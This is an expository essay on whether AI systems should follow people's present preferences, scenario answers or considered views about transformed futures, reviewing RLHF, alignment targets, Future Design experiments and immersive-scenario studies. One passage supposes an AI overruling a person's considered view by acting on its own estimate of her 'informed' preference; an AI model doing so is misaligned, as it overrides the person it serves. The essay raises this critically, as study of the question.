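# Present preferences or considered views about transformed futures: which should AI defer to?

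## The question and the terms it needs

Anyone who builds an AI system to serve people must decide what the system will treat as the standard of what those people want, or of what is good for them. That decision is a value specification. A common choice is deference, which means the system follows the person's own preference or judgement even where it would judge otherwise. Deference is simple enough when a person has one answer, but the same person may have two answers about a transformed future, meaning a future so unlike the present that living in it would probably change what people value. People often answer one way when asked in passing and another after imagining that future in detail. Telling the system to do what people want does not specify which answer it should follow.

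Suppose a pollster asks Maya, a bookkeeper, one morning whether she wants a future in which AI does all paid work, and she says no. She spends the afternoon inside a detailed scenario of that future, following herself through an ordinary week in which she has a monthly income without a job, has time for her father, and rehearses with a choir on weekday mornings. Before she leaves the scenario, someone asks her the pollster's question again, and she says yes. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes a similar existing system, which people use to co-write stories about their own lives under different policy futures.

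Suppose Maya has an AI assistant that manages her savings and writes to her representatives in her name. If it defers to the morning answer, it pays for a course that will keep her employable and writes in support of a law that reserves some occupations for people. If it defers to the evening answer, it drops the course, writes against the law, and presses for the public income that the scenario depended on. Maya can easily reverse either set of orders next week. A government that followed the same advice could not reverse it as easily. Training colleges and professional bodies are hard to reopen once the government has let them close, and a permanent ban on automation would bind people who come to want what Maya saw in the afternoon. Acting early and at scale on either answer could produce lock-in, the fixing of current values so that later, legitimate changes of mind have no effect.

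### What may have changed between the two answers

Maya's beliefs may have changed. In the morning she perhaps assumed that people without wages would be poor, and in the afternoon she read that everybody receives an income. On this reading, she wanted security all along and changed only her view of how to get it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe the general pattern in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. When people change their beliefs about what is true, what they find instrumentally valuable changes too. In that case, her yes is as reliable as the belief it rests on. Whether the income would arrive depends on economics and politics, and the scenario is no evidence on this because its writer stipulated the income.

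Alternatively, Maya may have learnt nothing new and only shifted her attention. She already knew in the morning that life without a job would leave time for her father, but the words "all paid work" made her think of redundancy. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of behavioural research in which people build answers on the spot from whatever considerations seem relevant. In the account they adopt of political opinions, a person holds a range of considerations and samples from them when asked, so a different sample produces a different answer. Wording alone can change people's choices, as when they hear "90% survival rate" rather than "10% mortality rate". If Maya's answers differ for this reason, neither deserves much more weight than the other until she has thought about both sets of considerations together.

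A deeper possibility is that Maya came to want something different for its own sake. In the morning she may have valued earning her keep, apart from the money, and by evening she may have cared less about it. That is preference change in the strict sense, a change in what a person wants and not only in their beliefs about how to get it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention people who take up an art form to appreciate it better, people who adopt a new way of life, and people whose values drift. They see no sense in which the later preferences are better informed or more rational than the earlier ones when the change comes from drift, an act of will or adapting to circumstances. If Maya changed in one of these ways, more facts about the future would not tell an assistant whether to follow her morning or her evening preferences.

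The remaining possibility is that she answered from a different standpoint. The pollster asked her as a bookkeeper with a mortgage in the present economy, while the scenario's writer invited her to answer as someone who had lived without a job for years. She could also have answered as a citizen, about what would be best for everyone. People can have different aims as parents than as employees without contradicting themselves. Similarly, she can truthfully say on the same day "I do not want to go through this change" and "having lived there, I would want to stay." An assistant that simply keeps the later statement has misunderstood her.

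More than one of these may have happened at once, and we can't tell which from her yes alone. Follow-up questions would help. Someone could tell Maya that the income is uncertain and see whether she still says yes. They could read her the considerations from the morning alongside those from the afternoon. Once she is back at her own kitchen table, they could ask whether she would vote today to move towards that future. If she says yes each time, it becomes more likely that what she ultimately wants has changed, though her no that morning may have been hasty and she may have wanted such a life for years.

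### Present preference, scenario answer, considered view

A present preference is what a person now wants or would choose, as their everyday choices or answers to plain questions show. Maya's no expresses a present preference. A scenario answer is what a person says or chooses while imagining, role-playing or being immersed in a described future. Her yes is a scenario answer. A considered view is a judgement that a person reaches through balanced reflection, with adequate information and time, and still holds afterwards. Maya does not yet have a considered view on the future of paid work.

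Maya's yes was not a considered view, although it came later and with far more detail behind it, because somebody else picked the detail. Scenario framing is a writer's choice of detail, viewpoint, tone, order and omission in presenting a future. Maya's scenario described a whole morning of choir practice but left out who sets the monthly income and what she could do if they cut it. She had only one afternoon, and she answered before she had left, so no one knows what she will say on Tuesday. If the writer bypassed her reasoning, the scenario was manipulation, a term whose exact boundary is disputed.

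According to Ghafouri and colleagues, genuine preferences tend to stay stable over time, survive equivalent rewordings, predict what the person actually does, and fit with the person's related attitudes. These characteristics give a rough way to tell how close an answer to a scenario is to a genuine preference. To test Maya's yes, one would ask her again in a month, put the question in other words, watch whether she starts to trade pay for free time when her employer offers the choice, and check whether her yes fits what she thinks about her nephew leaving school without a trade. An answer that passes is at least a settled preference of hers. A considered view also requires balanced reflection, since a lifelong prejudice would pass all of these tests. Her no from that morning needs the same tests and could fail them.

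Scenarios can still help people reach considered views. Maya may never have had a concrete picture of a week without work, and a scenario gives her one to reflect on. She might think about the afternoon for some months, talk to people who liked it less, and arrive at a yes, a no, or a yes that depends on who controls the income.

### Revealed, stated and informed preferences

Economists and AI researchers use another set of terms, which divide preferences in a different way. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a person's choices, such as Maya's decisions to go to work each day and to turn down early retirement. A stated preference is one that a person expresses directly, by comparing options or answering a question. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) uses "informed preference" to mean what a person would want if they were rational and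 informed.

Both of Maya's answers are stated preferences, so that label doesn't distinguish them. Her present preferences show in her working habits as well as in what she told the pollster. If she had spent pretend money in a role-playing game set in the future, her scenario answers would also have been choices.

Nobody can observe an informed preference. To get one, somebody has to replace Maya's actual preferences with those she would have under better conditions. This is called idealisation, and both full-information theories of a person's good and the AI proposal known as coherent extrapolated volition rely on it. A considered view is a judgement that the real Maya makes, and she can explain it or take it back. An AI might calculate that a fully informed Maya would say yes while the actual Maya, after a year of honest thought, says no. If the AI then acted on its estimate of her informed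 preference, it would overrule her considered view.

Gabriel observes that revealed preferences give reliable information only about choices people face in real life, which makes preferences about rare situations such as emergencies hard to model. Transformed futures pose the same problem, because nobody has ever chosen between having a job and living in an economy where AI does all paid work. Maya goes to her office every morning, but this shows little more than that she prefers wages to no wages under present arrangements.

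### What an AI could align with

Gabriel, a philosopher who wrote the paper at the AI company DeepMind, compares six possible targets for alignment, only some of which are preferences. Each fixes some fault in an earlier one but has problems of its own.

| Target | What the AI does | Gabriel's main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Literalism: King Midas got exactly what he asked for |
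| Expressed intentions | What the person means it to do | People can intend things that are misinformed, irrational or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows they prefer | Many different goals fit the same behaviour, and people choose things that harm them or settle for what deprivation has taught them to expect |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | Full information is compatible with any aim, including cruel or self-destructive ones |
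| Interests | What is objectively best for the person | A person's interest does not settle what they are entitled to, or how to trade it against other people's |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that | Somebody must choose which values, and by what right |

Maya's "no" fits easily into the upper rows, because she could give it as an instruction and her behaviour agrees with it. Her "yes" has no obvious row. Calling it an informed preference assumes that the afternoon informed her, which is the point in dispute. The interests row depends on what would be good for her rather than on either answer, but a transformed future might change both what she wants and what she needs to live well.

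Gabriel prefers principles that combine several of these targets. He thinks the central task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection, even though their moral beliefs differ widely. In Maya's case, that would mean looking for a rule about when each kind of answer counts, one that people who dread the end of paid work and people who long for it could both accept.

### How preferences enter AI systems today

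Developers get much of their information about preferences by asking people to compare outputs. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes in three stages. First, engineers fine-tune a pretrained language model on selected prompts and responses. Human raters then compare responses to the same prompt, and the engineers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which assigns each response a numerical score. Finally, they train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for straying too far from the first-stage model. The data typically consist of prompts, candidate responses and a label for the one the rater preferred, often with a timestamp.

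Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, note that a pairwise comparison records neither the rater's reasons nor the strength of the preference, and does not let raters separate what they personally like from what they think serves the public. Four things may have changed between Maya's answers, and a pairwise label identifies none of them. Raters are also asked a narrow question. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, they mostly make "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements, such as how well a response follows its instructions, which reveal little about what they want for their own lives.

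The mathematics behind the method makes a change of mind hard to represent at all. The most common model of choice in this work gives each option $c$ a probability

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right),$$

where $U$ measures how much the person values an outcome, $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, and $\beta$ says how reliably choices follow value. The standard methods hold $U$ fixed over time and put inconsistency down to noise. Feed in one no and one yes from Maya, and the best fit gives both options a probability of one half, which requires equal values for the two futures. The model then represents her as indifferent, which she was at neither moment.

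Open-ended questions recover some of the lost detail. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed 1,500 answers from PRISM, a survey of crowdworkers in 75 countries, in which people described in their own words how an AI should behave. The answers averaged 40 words, and the median respondent finished the survey of about 20 questions in 13 minutes, so the researchers treat these answers as "top of mind" preferences.

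In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Anthropic's Claude models to attend to a user's immediate desires, final goals, autonomy and long-term wellbeing. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the document directly in training, including to produce synthetic data and rank responses. One provision goes beyond present preferences by accepting a user's reliance on Claude if it is of a kind the person "would endorse on reflection".

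OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" that ranks instructions from the company, developers and users, with a small set of fixed rules and many defaults that users can override. OpenAI does not want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity as a goal of their own. It reasons that if it trained them to obey or refuse according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be deciding what is moral for everyone. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a later revision that has models go beyond their specific instructions and understand people's intentions and values, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

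Nearly all of this information comes from people speaking briefly, from within their present lives, about the task in front of them. Even when a written principle appeals to reflection, the model usually has to infer the reflective judgement from an ordinary conversation. The information can also include answers to scenarios. If Maya typed her yes to her assistant that afternoon, the assistant could not tell it from a present preference unless she mentioned the scenario.

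## Choices made from a future standpoint

Maya may have answered from a different standpoint that evening without wanting anything new. Japanese researchers have studied such shifts since the early 2010s in a programme called Future Design, in which some participants speak as members of a future generation while making a decision in the present. Saijo (2025), the economist who proposed the programme, explains in *Future design* that economists usually design institutions by taking people's preferences as fixed and arranging incentives around them, whereas Future Design tries to change the preferences themselves. It aims to strengthen what Saijo calls futurability, the ability to feel happiness in aiming for the happiness of future generations, even at some immediate loss.

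A short exercise in choosing from a future standpoint may change what people want, in which case their present preferences are less settled than they seem. Or it may only change whom they speak for, in which case the answers they give in the role are not their own preferences.

### One speaker for the future

Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016), in *Negotiating with the future*, ran the first laboratory game with students at Kochi University of Technology. Groups of three decided one after another. Each group chose option A or option B and then divided the money among its members. The first group could take 3,600 yen with A or 2,700 yen with B. Choosing A lowered both amounts by 900 yen (about nine dollars) for every group that followed. After $k$ earlier groups have chosen A, the next group faces

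$$A = 3600 - 900k, \qquad B = 2700 - 900k.$$

So choosing A always earns a group 900 yen more than choosing B, but it costs each later group 900 yen. If five groups all choose A, they receive 3,600, 2,700, 1,800, 900 and 0 yen, a total of 9,000. If all five choose B, the total is 13,500. Later groups cannot reward or punish earlier ones, so a group that cares only about its own money has no reason to choose B.

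In 35 of the 60 groups, one student drew a card that made them a representative of the future. The researchers told this student to negotiate "not according to your own benefits and preferences" but for the benefit of the groups that came after. The student had to announce the role to the other two and still received a share of the group's money. Among the groups without a representative, 28% chose B, compared with 60% of the groups with one.

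Part of that rise came from the representatives, about 70% of whom backed B by the end of the discussion. Because the researchers had told them to, their support does not show that they came to want B themselves. The other two members of each group are more informative, because nobody had told them to represent anyone. Nearly 54% of them ended up backing B, compared with 28% of the students in groups without a representative.

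Kamijo and colleagues also measured how generously each student tended to divide money with others. Without a representative, only groups whose three members were all generous by this measure chose B. With a representative, the number of generous members made no clear difference, so having a representative seems to have made up for a lack of generous members.

The researchers concede that the other members may just have conformed. They may also have expected representatives in later groups to press for B, making their own sacrifice less likely to be wasted. Groups with a representative talked for almost six minutes on average, compared with three and a half for groups without one, and about a fifth of the groups with a representative still disagreed at the end. This looks more like argument than quiet conformity, though some members may have given way just to finish. The evidence is also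 weaker than it would be from 60 independent groups, because the 60 groups came from only 12 sequences, and groups could read the earlier decisions in their sequence on a whiteboard.

### Taking the role and giving it up

According to Saijo, when researchers repeated the game in Dhaka, groups chose B about 30% of the time with or without a representative. *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and a potential resolution* (Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo, 2023) examines another procedure, "future ahead and back". All three members first imagine that they belong to the next group and say what they would want the present group to choose. They then return to their own position and choose again. If the two choices agree, the decision stands, and if not, they take a majority vote. Saijo reports that this raised the share choosing B to over 80%.

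We learn more about people's own preferences from this procedure, because they make the final choice as themselves. But they had just said, in front of two companions, what they would want a present group to do. Anyone who then chose A had to contradict themselves in front of the same two people.

In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021) had 97 students each play 36 versions of the game alone. The versions differed in what earlier players had chosen and in how many more selfish choices it would take to exhaust the resource. One version counted for real money, but the students didn't know which. In each version, 55 students simply chose, while the other 42 first imagined being the next player and made a request of the current one, then made their own choice. The first group picked B, the sustainable option,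 33.7% of the time, and the second group picked it 44.5% of the time.

Comparing students rather than individual choices gives only weak evidence for that gap. If the exercise had no effect, a difference this large would still turn up about 7% of the time. The gap looks decisive only when all 3,492 choices are counted separately, even though each student made 36 of them. The group that imagined the future happened to include a smaller share of students who were generous to strangers (33% against 55%), so the raw gap may understate the effect. Adjusting for this and for the state of the game gave a gap of about 16 percentage points. That figure is uncertain too, because the students took the generosity test after the game, when the exercise might already have affected their answers.

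The exercise mattered most when the resource was almost gone. The researchers estimated from a statistical model that, at that point, students who simply chose had a 27% chance of choosing B, compared with 47% for students who had imagined the future. With plenty left, the figures were 41% and 44%. Students in the ordinary game seem to have given up on later players once the position looked hopeless, and speaking for the next player first seems to have prevented this.

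Shahen and colleagues suggest two reasons. A student who has just asked for B from the next player's position may feel uncomfortable choosing A a moment later. Or imagining that position may make the student care more about whoever will occupy it. Caring more would change what the student wants, at least for a while, whereas discomfort at being inconsistent would not, and might disappear as soon as the student forgot the request.

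Saijo describes a related experiment in which people divide income within the present generation. Those of higher social status give themselves more, but when they make the same division as imaginary future people, they split the money almost equally. They cannot have done this by learning what future people need, because the money was for people alive now. The role seems to have made them impartial by removing their own stake. Impartiality is valuable when the question is what a society should do, but Maya's assistant also has to know what she wants given her own stake in the outcome.

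### From games to policy

Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, tested the idea on carbon taxes by surveying 950 adults in Taiwan at the end of 2021. About half of them imagined taking a time machine to 2050 and wrote about the scenery, the air and people's lives there. They then imagined travelling back and read "You are now a representative for future generations." Everyone compared four carbon taxes with no carbon tax. According to the survey, each tax would add NT$11,000 to a person's yearly electricity bill and leave emissions in 2050 at half their 2005 level, while emissions would rise by 41% without a tax. Support for each tax over no tax was 11 to 13 percentage points higher among people who had imagined the journey.

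Respondents' answers did not affect their payment, since everyone received the same small voucher. The comparison group had no writing task, so some of the effect may come from spending longer on the subject of climate change. The participants who imagined being in 2050 answered while still in that role. Kuo and colleagues also varied the order of the rows in the table of policies. For two of the four taxes, support rose by about 7 points when the income of the poorest households came last, nearest the button. This was more than half the increase in support for those taxes from imagining 2050.

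Kuo and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Shaw and colleagues, in which participants imagined living conditions in the future but became no more willing to donate to environmental organisations. Kuo and colleagues think this may be because nobody asked the participants to represent future generations or to advise the present one. If so, the role accounts for the extra support for carbon taxes, and picturing 2050 did little by itself. The answers would then be poor evidence of what the respondents want for themselves. This explanation remains a guess, because donating money differs from choosing a tax in a survey, and Kuo and colleagues did not test the effect of picturing 2050 without the role.

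In *Consumers' values and preferences for long-term policies in multifaceted rice production*, Nakagawa, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave 153 Japanese consumers four options for national rice policy. The mildest would shrink production to match falling rice consumption. The most drastic would expand production with digital technology and farm reform, but small farms would close. Participants gave their preferences about a week before a 30-minute online discussion in small teams and again after it. Half the teams spoke as people of 2053 looking back on 2023, and began their statements with "Now, in 2053". They practised by discussing what they would like to tell the people of the 1980s. Before taking final answers, the researchers told them the role was over and asked them to answer from the standpoint of 2023.

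Support for the most drastic option rose from 52% to 65% in the teams that had spoken from 2053 and from 40% to 45% in the others. Nakagawa and colleagues calculate that speaking from 2053 roughly doubled the odds of preferring a more ambitious option. But their calculation uses the final answers without adjusting for the first ones, when support for the drastic option was already 12 points higher in the teams that would later speak from 2053. After speaking from 2053, 18 people moved towards more drastic options and 7 moved away, almost the same as the 19 and 8 in the other teams. Much of the movement may therefore have come from the reading and discussion that both groups did, which are also the main parts of a deliberative poll.

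The preferences of an imaginary future generation are also only present people's guesses, and those guesses get worse the more the future differs from the present. People who spoke as if from 2053 still had their present concerns about rice culture and food security, but real adults of 2053 may have grown up on bread and noodles and not miss rice culture.

The town of Yahaba in northern Japan has gone furthest in using the method. In 2015, the national government asked municipalities for a vision of 2060. Some Yahaba residents planned from the present, while others put on *happi* festival coats and spoke as residents of 2060 at their current ages. Saijo says the first group mostly carried current worries forward, such as a shortage of nursing homes. The second group proposed a nature park on Mount Nansho, in honour of a well-known author who had climbed it. In a later session on the water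 supply, the same residents proposed raising water rates, which the town then did.

Households in Yahaba now pay more for water as a result, so the decision had real consequences, unlike the answers to the Taiwanese survey. But the evidence comes from the programme's founder and covers only one town, with no similar town for comparison. The residents may have come to care more about their successors, or they may have learnt something about the waterworks that would have persuaded them even if they had not worn the coats.

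### Directing attention without a role

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) changed people's answers about the future without asking them to represent anyone. Their studies, with 2,507 participants in total, adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that compares no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked these from best to worst in that order. The researchers then asked those participants whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. Someone who picks the last two finds extinction uniquely bad, because losing the last 20% of people matters more to them than losing the first 80%.

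Some participants got only this question. Others first read a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, including the possibility that humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe and go on to a long future. Those given a utopian version read that survival would lead to a very long future, "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression.

| Participants | Plain question | Long-term reminder | Utopian future |
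|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| American public | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | not tested | 77% |

*Share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order.*

The reminder contained little that an adult would not already know, so the doubling in both public samples looks like a shift of attention. The utopian version also added a fact about the future. In a separate American sample, Schubert and colleagues found that people expected the future to be only about as good as the present. Without changing their preferences, a person can think that extinction is not uniquely bad given the future they expect, but that it would be if the future were a paradise. An AI that took the 77% as the British public's view of extinction would attribute to people a forecast that they probably do not believe.

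The plain question isn't neutral either. When the victims were zebras, 44% of the British participants found extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people who hear about human deaths focus on the victims and neglect what would have come later. If they are right, the low figures in the first column also depend on what people were paying attention to.

### Whether preferences changed

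The role-playing experiments face another objection. In *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences*, Agneman, Henriks and colleagues (2024) argue that having participants play future generations increases the risk of social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. A student told to stand up for later groups can easily guess which choice will seem admirable.

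Their alternative, which they tried on 1,615 Swedish adults, involves no role-playing. Participants read an estimate of how many descendants they would have over the next 250 years and divided imaginary resources between people living today and people in 2100, 2300 and 2500. They then rated four climate policies, each with an estimate of what it would cost them personally. A comparison group rated the policies first. Thinking about descendants raised average support by about 0.4 points on a 10-point scale. An exploratory analysis found the effect among women and nonbinary participants but not among men. Moral attention can therefore change people's answers without asking them to speak for anyone else, though the change here was small. Participants may still have wanted to please the researchers, since the policy questions came straight after the task about descendants.

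However, a wish to please researchers cannot easily explain why some procedures failed. The representative in Dhaka had no effect. Saijo also reports that laboratory tests found no benefit from Demeny voting, which gives parents extra votes on behalf of their children, or from a "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose without knowing what position they will occupy. If participants were only giving the generous answer they thought researchers wanted, these procedures should have worked too, unless they made that answer harder to guess.

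Saijo describes a field experiment in Nepal that changed behaviour more simply, without asking people to imagine being anyone else. When people knew that their reasons would be made public and kept for later generations, the share choosing the sustainable option rose from 64% to 85%. Perhaps they already thought the sustainable option was right, and expecting others to read their reasons was enough to make them act on it.

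None of these experiments addresses the part of Maya's question that concerns her own life. They test views about how much people should give up for others, or how bad it would be if others never lived. A person could choose B in every round of the game and still dread a week without work. An AI assistant could learn something from Maya's choices about what she thinks present people owe to later ones, and use it when writing to her representatives about public debt or carbon taxes. But those choices would be a poor guide to whether she wants to give up bookkeeping. Immersive and AI-written scenarios address that question more directly, since they can place her inside the life she is judging.

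If the exercises changed what people want, the change should outlast the session, but there is little evidence on whether it does. Nakagawa and colleagues cite two of their own earlier experiments as showing lasting effects on attitudes, and Kuo and colleagues cite a study that found persistent changes in food consumption. Saijo reports that some citizens and officials in Yahaba changed their ways of living and thinking. But Nakagawa and colleagues did not follow up with their rice consumers, and Saijo calls for longer studies. In the games and the Taiwanese survey, the researchers recorded people's choices within minutes of the exercise, so these results don't show whether a student who chose B in Kochi would have chosen it again a month later.

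## What vivid and immersive scenarios change

Maya's afternoon scenario made claims about the future, such as a monthly income for everyone, and it also gave her a picture of her own week. If the claims changed her answer, her assistant can check whether they are likely to come true. But if the picture changed it, the assistant has no prediction to check and must decide whether an answer deserves more trust because the person saw the same facts more vividly.

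To tell these apart, an experimenter has to vary how vivid a description is without changing its facts. *Framing Matters* (2026) describes a strict way to do this for a written choice. It uses a prompt to rewrite an option either as a scene happening now, in the present tense, or as a detached, analytical statement, and neither version may expand on the consequences. Experiments with immersive scenarios are rarely this strict, because it is hard to immerse people in a future without telling them more about it.

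### Co-writing a story about one's own life

Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran two experiments in 2026 with the system they present in *The As-If Machine*. The first, in April, was about cuts to American science funding, and the second, in August, was about cyberattacks on satellites.

A participant in the science experiment first named their greatest health concern and described their finances, how they unwind after a stressful day and what they do on a typical Friday afternoon. One AI agent used these answers to write the opening of a story in which the participant phones a specialist and learns that the next appointment is 14 months away. The scheduler explains that the hospital has lost a federal grant for training specialists. A second agent predicted how this would affect the participant, and a third turned the predictions into a plot that the participant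 did not see. The participant then continued the story for about six minutes. Whenever they paused, a fourth agent used the plot to suggest the next few words, which they could accept or ignore.

The satellite experiment worked the same way. People said how much cash they had at home and whom they would most want to reach in an emergency, then wrote for seven minutes about an attack that knocked out navigation, phones and card payments.

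Across both experiments, participants accepted 4,068 of the AI's 23,496 suggestions. The AI mostly supplied settings and physical details, while participants supplied the worry and panic. The researchers had told the AI to leave emotions to the writer because early testers objected when it finished their sentences with feelings they did not have.

In each experiment, one comparison group read a story by experts about the same issue, and another used the As-If Machine to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or sounds turning into colours. Afterwards, everyone rated how close the issue felt to their own life and answered questions about policy. The table shows how much higher the co-writers scored, in standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.16 lifts an average person above about 56% of the comparison group, and 0.54 lifts them above about 71%.

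| Gain from co-writing | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite security (894 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with the expert story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with the expert story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

Asked how important satellite security was to them personally, co-writers gave an average rating of 83 out of 100, compared with 72 for readers of the expert story and 69 for the unrelated writers. In the science experiment, co-writers wanted 19% of federal spending to go to the National Institutes of Health, compared with 17% in both other groups.

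The gains in closeness are less surprising than they look, because one of the questions was whether participants could clearly imagine how cuts to science funding might affect them, and the co-writers had just spent six minutes imagining that. Almost equal gains in closeness came with very different changes in what people supported, which is more informative.

Neither experiment held the facts constant. In the science experiment, the expert story was about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new immunotherapy, while the co-writers wrote about a long wait for treatment. The 0.16 therefore reflects a difference in the argument for funding science as well as in vividness. The satellite comparison is fairer, since the expert story also described the everyday consequences of an attack, but the co-writers still seem to have learnt new facts. When the researchers asked what had been effective, about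 a third of the substantive answers mentioned services participants hadn't realised they depended on, or weaknesses such as never carrying cash. Someone who wants more spent on satellite security after learning that their bank card depends on satellites may have changed only a factual belief.

The researchers also chose how the satellite story would end, telling the AI to include "no fix, no rescue, no hopeful pivot". A test for steering would have to vary choices like this. More than a third of the substantive criticisms in that experiment were that the story seemed implausible, and one participant called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable."

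A personal story can also narrow what people think about. In the science experiment, about 13% of the substantive criticisms came from people who had focused on their own predicament and lost sight of funding as a public question. Maya's scenario described her going to choir practice, so by evening she may similarly have been judging a pleasant week rather than the economy the pollster had asked about.

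### Why familiarity may matter

Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that support for science funding moved less because people already had settled views on it. Over two years, American national news outlets mentioned science funding in 493 stories and satellite or space cybersecurity in 17. Political ideology explained 3.9% of the variation in the comparison groups' attitudes to science funding and 0.7% for satellites. Participants in the science experiment were about twice as likely as those in the satellite experiment to mention a view they already held.

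Differences within the science experiment fit this account. Among the 488 people who had rated their familiarity with science funding at 1 or 2 out of 7, co-writing raised support by 0.32 standard deviations more than the expert story did. Among the other 519, it made no difference. In the satellite experiment, the corresponding gains were 0.68 for the less familiar group and 0.47 for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

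Familiarity could matter in two ways. People who know little about an issue have more to learn from a story about it. They also have fewer other considerations to draw on, so on the account that Ghafouri and colleagues adopt, they will answer mostly from the story they have just written. In that case, a different scenario could have led them to a different answer, and their answer wouldn't show that they had learned anything.

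The researchers did not vary how settled people's views were, so the explanation remains tentative. They checked whether the gap between the experiments could be due to software changes, differences between the samples or answers already at the top of the scale, and found little sign that it was. The change of questions may still have contributed. Half of the attitude score in the science experiment came from asking how much American science had benefited people like the participant over the past decade, and a story about a future delay gives little reason to revise that answer. On average, co-writers and unrelated writers answered almost the same.

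If familiarity limits the effect, answers about transformed futures should be easy to change, since nobody has lived in one. Maya has earned her living for decades but has never lived in an economy without jobs. A scenario might change her opinion of the future a lot without changing her opinion of bookkeeping. But both experiments used bad futures that disrupted present-day life. The researchers have not yet tested a good future, and they measured attitudes only immediately after the writing.

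### Psychological distance and narrative transportation

Psychologists have two main explanations for why such stories change minds. The first is psychological distance, or how remote an event seems in time, place, social connection or likelihood. People tend to think about remote events abstractly, and a story that brings an event closer makes it concrete and relevant to their own lives. The second is narrative transportation, or immersion in a story. Transported readers picture the events, respond to them emotionally and argue less with the message.

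Whether to trust an answer to a scenario depends partly on which explanation is right. If Maya said yes because she saw for the first time how the end of paid work would affect her and her father, she may have noticed something true and important. But if she was absorbed in the scenario, she may have stopped raising objections that would occur to her again at the kitchen table.

Ashkinaze and colleagues designed their system to produce transportation, with vivid imagery and a clear chain of cause and effect. Yet their results favour closeness. They used a mediation analysis, which divides an effect into the parts that appear to run through other variables. Each part is the product of the links along its path. Combining both experiments and comparing the co-writers with readers of the expert stories (1,265 people), they estimated three paths from co-writing to policy attitudes:

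| Path | Links | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Through closeness alone | 0.37 × 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Through closeness, then transportation | 0.37 × 0.61 × 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Through transportation alone | 0.01 × 0.21 | 0.00 |

*The researchers calculated the effects before rounding the links.*

For example, co-writing raised closeness by 0.37, and each additional unit of closeness was associated with 0.42 more support among people who were equally transported. Together, the three paths account for 59% of the effect on attitudes.

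This does not establish that closeness caused the change. The researchers randomly assigned the writing tasks but could not do the same for closeness, and they measured closeness, transportation and attitudes in the same sitting. A person who has just decided that satellite security matters may call it relevant to their life for that reason. Alternatively, learning that card payments depend on satellites may raise both ratings separately. The researchers calculate that a hidden influence of this kind would have to be fairly strong to remove the path through closeness altogether, producing a correlation between the unexplained parts of closeness and attitudes of about 0.4 in the science experiment and 0.6 in the satellite experiment.

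The wording of the questions may also favour closeness over transportation, because participants rated closeness and policy attitudes with questions about the issue, but transportation with questions about the story. In the satellite experiment, participants answered a closeness question about whether satellite security felt relevant to their lives and an attitude question about how important it was to them personally. These questions are so similar that the answers would agree whatever effect the co-writing had.

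The science experiment gives another reason for doubt. By increasing closeness, co-writing should have raised support by 0.33 standard deviations compared with unrelated writing. Support rose by 0.10, which could be chance. If the 0.33 estimate is right, co-writing must also have lowered support by 0.23 in some other way, and nobody knows how. Perhaps the story put some people off, or perhaps closeness affects support less than the correlation implies.

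### Moral dilemmas in text and in virtual reality

Virtual reality immerses people more fully than writing does. Psychologists have compared the choices people make when they face moral dilemmas in a headset with answers to a written version. In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people who read about this say they would not push him.

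Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Morality*, gave half of their participants the written dilemma and put the other half on a virtual bridge, where they could push the man with a joystick. They ran the experiment first with psychology students and then with members of the public. Niforatos, Palma and colleagues (2020), in *Would you do it?*, used the milder version of the dilemma, in which pulling a lever diverts the trolley towards one person. They split 60 participants between two studies, and only 30 faced the trolley. Each made five choices on paper and the same five in a headset, with a different person in danger each time.

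| Share who chose to sacrifice one person to save five | In text | In virtual reality |
|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, 40 students | 20% thought it acceptable, 10% said they would do it | 70% |
| Footbridge, 60 members of the public | 10% thought it acceptable, 10% said they would do it | 63% |
| Lever, 30 students and university staff | 77% | 82% |

*The remaining participants let the trolley continue towards the five.*

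The footbridge results are striking, though the groups were small. In the student experiment, 14 of 20 people pushed the man, while 2 of 20 readers said they would. The lever result is much weaker. The 30 participants pulled the lever in 123 of 150 choices in virtual reality and 115 of 150 on paper.

The other 30 participants in Niforatos and colleagues' study decided how to interrogate a man who had hidden bombs in public places. When the same man had escaped from prison and begun planning another attack, participants never chose physical torture on paper but chose it 33% of the time in virtual reality.

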